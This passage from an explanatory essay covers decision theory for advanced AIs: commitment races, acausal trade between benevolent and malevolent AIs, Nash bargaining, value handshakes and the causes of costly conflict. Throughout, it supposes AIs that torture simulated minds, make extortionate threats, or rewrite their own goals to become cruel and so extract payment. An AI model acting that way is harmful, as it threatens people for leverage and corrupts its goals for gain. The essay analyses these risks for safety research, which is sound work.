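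The example also assumes that the other player adjusts its demands to the policy it faces. A player who committed to demanding $6 without looking at that policy won't adjust, and may have reasoned that any willingness to compromise would weaken its position.

### Why updatelessness may not help

An agent that follows UDT never needs to fear information, because it can learn about a threat and still act as it would have wanted to beforehand. It may still be vulnerable to threats, though, because it has to choose that policy using the beliefs it had beforehand, and these may be poor.

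In a game of Chicken where winning is worth 10, yielding 0 and crashing −100, an agent that is 95 per cent confident that its opponent will yield to a commitment expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from committing, which is better than yielding. If its opponent starts with the same confidence, both commit and both get −100, even though each followed the policy that looked best in advance.

The agent could try to learn more before fixing its policy, and thinking carefully about an opponent is one way to learn what the opponent will do. This thinking is useful only if it can affect the agent's policy, but the opponent may be able to exploit a policy that depends on what the agent learns. No general rule determines which facts an agent should respond to, and agents with different starting beliefs will choose differently.

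Greater intelligence doesn't obviously solve this. A superintelligence can easily beat a human at Go, but it has no such advantage over a copy of itself. AIs that are better at finding fair agreements may also be better at getting a little more than their share.

### A solution from 2025 and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an AI can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates anyone else. By this argument, the researchers in the story about the paperclip AI should have bound themselves to refuse all threats before they ran any simulations.

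The post also proposes a way to keep clashes small. Two AIs each commit to demanding a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both demand 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so the clash destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

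The further penalty discourages greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70 per cent at no risk, because it would still keep 49 per cent if the other AI turned out to want 51. If both apply the penalty, the greedy AI ends up with 28 per cent and the other with 9.

Within days, the post's author found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. He had first noticed that, before committing to anything, an AI might accidentally imagine another AI accurately enough to be vulnerable to its threats, but he still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later he dropped the claim that an AI could easily resist acausal influence by not simulating others until it had committed. He now defends only the part about the pie, which can stop a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster.

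That part depends on the two AIs making similar guesses about what is fair. When both ask for the same share, every point above 50 costs each of them three points:

| Both demand | Each ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 67% or more | nothing | all of it |

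## Could benevolent and malevolent AIs trade instead?

Clashing commitments can destroy much of what two AIs could have shared. A deal would avoid that, but only if each side can offer something the other wants.

If the benevolent AI wants only to reduce suffering and the malevolent AI wants only to increase it, they have nothing to trade. Even a truce would be useless to them, because if both made proportionally fewer copies, a victim's prospects would hardly change, and neither AI has any other use for the computing power this would free.

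*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives a human example of a truce that does help. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both support. People with opposite views on one issue can trade as long as they aren't opposed on everything.

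Both AIs can gain from a trade if just one of them cares about a second thing. If the benevolent AI also valued art, it could use the freed computers to make some, and let the malevolent AI win slightly more of the contest in return. But the victims would then suffer more, so it would be better to offer the malevolent AI something harmless instead.

### Paying a torturer in paperclips

Suppose the malevolent AI wants paperclips as well as suffering. Refraining from torture costs it 1 and is worth 10 to the benevolent AI. Making a batch of paperclips costs the benevolent AI 1 and is worth 3 to the malevolent AI. Each cell gives the benevolent AI's gain first:

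| | Malevolent AI refrains | Malevolent AI tortures |
|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent AI makes paperclips** | 9, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Benevolent AI makes none** | 10, −1 | 0, 0 |

The trade leaves the benevolent AI 9 better off and the malevolent AI 2 better off, each on its own scale. But each would do even better by taking the other's help and giving nothing, so under CDT neither helps.

Under EDT, an AI should help if doing so raises the probability that the other AI helps it by more than the loss from helping divided by the gain from being helped. This threshold is 1/3 for the malevolent AI and 1/10 for the benevolent AI.

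Offering more batches would make the malevolent AI easier to persuade. With two batches, its threshold falls to 1/6 and the benevolent AI's rises to 1/5. With x batches, the thresholds are 1/(3x) and x/10, which are equal at about 1.8 batches. If each AI's choice shifts the other's probability by less than about 0.18, the threshold at that point, no number of batches makes the trade worthwhile for both.

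### Dividing the gains

If both AIs were sure to keep the deal, any payment between a third of a batch and ten batches would leave both better off. They can't haggle, so each has to work out the same figure alone, which Treutlein treats as a bargaining problem. Distant reasoners are most likely to agree on a solution that follows from a few simple principles. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two AIs' gains. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but grants that this may be partly due to Nash's fame.

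In the paperclip example, let d be the amount by which each AI's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. Compared with refusing, the benevolent AI expects to gain 10d − x and the malevolent AI expects to gain 3xd − 1. Maximising the product gives these results:

| Shift in probability (d) | Batches of paperclips | Benevolent AI's expected gain | Malevolent AI's expected gain |
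|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.18 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

In Treutlein's own model, each AI assigns a probability to every type that another AI might have. When there are enough universes, what an AI does in its own hardly matters to its total, because nearly everything it values depends on the others. With two types, a compromise is good for an AI if

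P(another AI is of the other type) × gain from that AI's help > P(another AI is of its own type) × loss from that AI's compromise

An AI that thinks everyone shares its goals has nobody to trade with.

Turchin assumes that malevolent AIs are about a million times rarer than benevolent ones. Suppose all the AIs care about paperclips or suffering wherever they occur. If every benevolent AI made a whole batch, the benevolent side would give up about 100,000 times as much as it gained. But if each made a millionth of a batch, there would be one batch for every malevolent AI, and both sides would gain as before. Rarity therefore doesn't rule out a trade, but the two sides have to agree on how rare malevolent AIs are. A malevolent AI that thought one AI in a thousand was malevolent would expect only a thousandth of a batch for each malevolent AI, and would refuse the trade.

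The gains can also shrink faster than the probability of finding a partner. In two of Treutlein's examples, two equally common types have equal resources, and each can spend them on either type's goal. Treutlein's formulas give these gains over no trade:

| Probability that another AI has the other goal | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm (a billion units of resources) |
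|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root utility, when a partner is already unlikely, halving its probability cuts the gain to about a quarter. Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease", because an AI expects less help from an unlikely partner and the partner also puts less into helping. With logarithmic utility, an AI achieves most of what it wants with its first few resources, so it can give up many of the rest and lose little.

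A benevolent AI that cares about each sufferer's chance of relief is in a good position to trade, because the thousandth rescue copy of a sufferer adds almost nothing to that chance. A malevolent AI that cares only about the number of painful moments loses the same amount with each one it gives up.

Even a deal that benefits everyone can fail if some of the parties would do better without the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without a deal. Two of them could get 5 each by cooperating, but the third can do little for either of them. The Nash solution for all three gives the two 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, so the two have reason to leave. Benevolent AIs with different goals could likewise leave out a malevolent AI that asked for too much.

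Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists when payoffs are additively separable and players outside a coalition don't make threats. In some cases, though, every stable compromise leaves someone worse off than if all the players had ignored one another.

### Values handshakes

Two AIs could agree on a shared goal instead of exchanging favours. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which the AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Similarly, *Gains from trade* recommends that agents that meet put their goals on a common scale, add them and both maximise the sum.

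*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) shows why rivals might prefer trading to fighting. In its example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of controlling the first powerful AI and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and keep the large, majestic ones. If both sides value this compromise at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

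Tomasik expects each side's weight in a compromise to depend on its chance of winning a fight. With exactly opposite goals, this leaves the weaker side with nothing. Let u stand for how well minds fare, and suppose the benevolent AI has a weight of 0.6 and the malevolent AI 0.4. The combined goal is

0.6u − 0.4u = 0.2u

A successor with this goal would act just as the benevolent AI would have acted alone, so the malevolent AI would do better to keep its 40 per cent chance of winning. If the malevolent AI also values paperclips (c), the combined goal is 0.2u + 0.4c, and the successor makes paperclips and doesn't want to torture anyone. But if the weights are reversed, the goal is −0.2u + 0.6c, and the successor still wants suffering. On these figures, a handshake protects the victims only if the benevolent side is stronger.

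The result also depends on the scale used for each goal. One proposal rescales the goals so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can make a deal worse than no deal for one side, and gives an example in which one player loses 1 and the other gains 3.

AIs that disagree about the facts have a further problem. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* discusses a design by Critch in which a single agent serves several parties and gives more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better, so the parties are in effect betting on their beliefs. But a bet about how many malevolent AIs exist in other universes could never be settled, because nobody could observe the answer.

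AIs in contact could let each other inspect copies of themselves before merging their goals. AIs in separate universes would each have to rewrite their own goals and trust that the other was doing the same.

### Norms instead of bargains

Critch thinks bargaining with one imagined partner at a time is inefficient. An agent could instead work out which norms a wide range of agents would accept, and follow those. He calls this "acausal normalcy" and compares it to what moral philosophers do when they ask which rules everyone has reason to follow.

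A mathematical result called Payor's lemma shows how agents could settle on a norm without simulating one another. Let x be the statement that all the agents in some group follow the norm. Suppose each follows it if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". Leaving aside limits on the length of proofs, the argument runs as follows:

1. If x is true, then the statement "if x is provable, then x is true" is true as well.
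2. So if x is provable, that statement is also provable.
3. Agents that can prove the statement follow the norm, which makes x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together prove that if x is provable, then x is true.
5. The agents can find this proof, so they follow the norm.

Critch suggests that respect for boundaries would be among the most widely accepted norms. A person's skin, a garden fence and a national border are all boundaries, and respecting them means getting consent before crossing. Such a norm would forbid torture, and it could also distinguish capture copies from rescue copies, because a happy man at breakfast wouldn't agree to continue in agony, while most people on fire would welcome relief.

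The lemma applies only to agents that already have the right policy, and an AI that wants suffering has no obvious reason to adopt it. Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms. Benevolent AIs could use these norms to coordinate with one another, and perhaps to refuse certain kinds of trade together, but they would still need another way to influence malevolent AIs.

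### Should a benevolent AI pay a torturer?

A benevolent AI might refuse to deal with torturers on principle. Tomasik notes that offering people money to compromise on a value they hold sacred can make them less willing, but they are more open to a deal if they get something else they hold sacred. Ord argues that moral rules about what a person may do still leave room for trade. A rule against torturing people doesn't forbid making paperclips, so a benevolent AI could follow it strictly and still make them as its side of the trade. In the paperclip example, refusing would give up a gain of 9 that consists mostly of people being spared torture.

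Trading might also encourage cruelty. Ord imagines a man who doesn't care about animals and starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Similarly, an AI that wants only paperclips gets none from the benevolent AI, but if it also wanted to torture people, it could get some by agreeing not to. So it has a reason to rewrite its goals, and people who want paperclips have a reason to build cruel AIs.

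The benevolent AI could limit its offer to a third of a batch, just enough to make up for what a genuine torturer gives up. But an AI that had made itself cruel to get the offer would still gain by its original goal, because it would otherwise have received no paperclips.

Ord is less worried about such incentives, because people would stop offering deals if they thought the offers were making things worse. That works when people can see the results, but a benevolent AI couldn't see whether its offers were producing more torturers in other universes, so it would have to predict this.

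A torturer that asks for too much is like the player who demands an unfair share of $10. If the benevolent AI refuses large demands often enough, the torturer gains nothing by making them.

### Would the two AIs reason alike?

Trade under EDT requires each AI's choice to be evidence about the other's. The two AIs might differ only in the sign of their goals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. An agent that favours simple hypotheses should therefore take seriously the idea that others are like it. Reversing the sign of one agent's goals would add very little to the description.

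However, the agents in that paper also observe each other, and a long run of identical actions helps convince them that they are alike. AIs in separate universes would have to rely on their initial beliefs.

Even the same model can reason in different ways. When Kundu and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that the other player was 80 per cent similar to it, it sometimes calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4, and it cooperated. At other times it defected, arguing that both players would see that defecting earns more points whatever the other does.

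The two AIs' situations also differ, since one has to make paperclips and the other has to stop torturing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* lists many such differences, including how common an agent's values are, how much others know about them and how easy they are to serve. The post argues that agents can cooperate despite these differences if they choose a general rule together, such as the one that would bring everyone the largest gains, and then apply it to their own circumstances.

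It also warns that agents may deceive themselves about which rule they are following. A benevolent AI might adopt the rule "cooperate with everyone except torturers" and regard it as impartial. But if the more general rule behind its choice is "exclude agents whose goals I find abhorrent", a malevolent AI that reasons the same way will exclude benevolent ones.

### When trade fails

Rational agents sometimes fight even when they would all prefer a deal. Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. He lists causes of such conflicts, building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on war.

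One reason trade can fail is private information. Suppose a benevolent AI gains 10 if a malevolent AI stops torturing, and loses 1 for each batch of paperclips it makes in return. 95 per cent of malevolent AIs would stop for one batch, while the rest enjoy torture more and would stop only for two. If the benevolent AI makes one batch, it gains 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average. If it makes two, it gains 10 − 2 = 8. It therefore makes one, and 5 per cent of the torturers carry on, although both sides would have preferred a deal at two batches.

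AIs that were in contact could reveal how much they wanted something, for example by letting others inspect copies of them. Clifton warns that even this may be too difficult for very complex AIs, because finding out how willing one is to fight might require simulations that take a lot of computation. An AI can only infer what an AI in a separate universe wants.

Agents may also fight because they can't commit to peace. Two countries might rather draw lots for a holy site than go to war over it, but once the lots are drawn, the loser has no reason to accept the result. The AIs in the paperclip example have the same problem, because nobody can make either of them keep a deal. A strong enough correlation between their choices would solve it.

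But correlation doesn't guarantee that they have the same deal in mind. One may insist on five batches when the other has committed to making two. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance on another round of bargaining in case their commitments clash, and a further round after that if necessary. Distant AIs would have to settle on the same sequence of rounds without discussing it.

Sometimes there is no deal that both sides would prefer. This happens with pure spite, where one agent wants only the opposite of what another wants, as with the two AIs that have nothing to trade. It can also happen when each additional unit of resources is worth more to an agent than the last. Tomasik imagines an AI that values a happy brain by the square of its size. To this AI, an even chance of getting all the matter, M, is worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4, so it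 would rather gamble on a fight than accept an equal split.

Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but milder forms could still make deals harder to reach. Training might produce them by rewarding AIs for outscoring their opponents, since an AI can then succeed by harming them as well as by doing better itself. Developers could avoid training AIs this way.

Designers could also give a benevolent AI a "surrogate goal", which would make it take a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, as seriously as a threat to torture people. An extortionist could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. But an AI that wanted suffering for its own sake would have no interest in simulating clouds.
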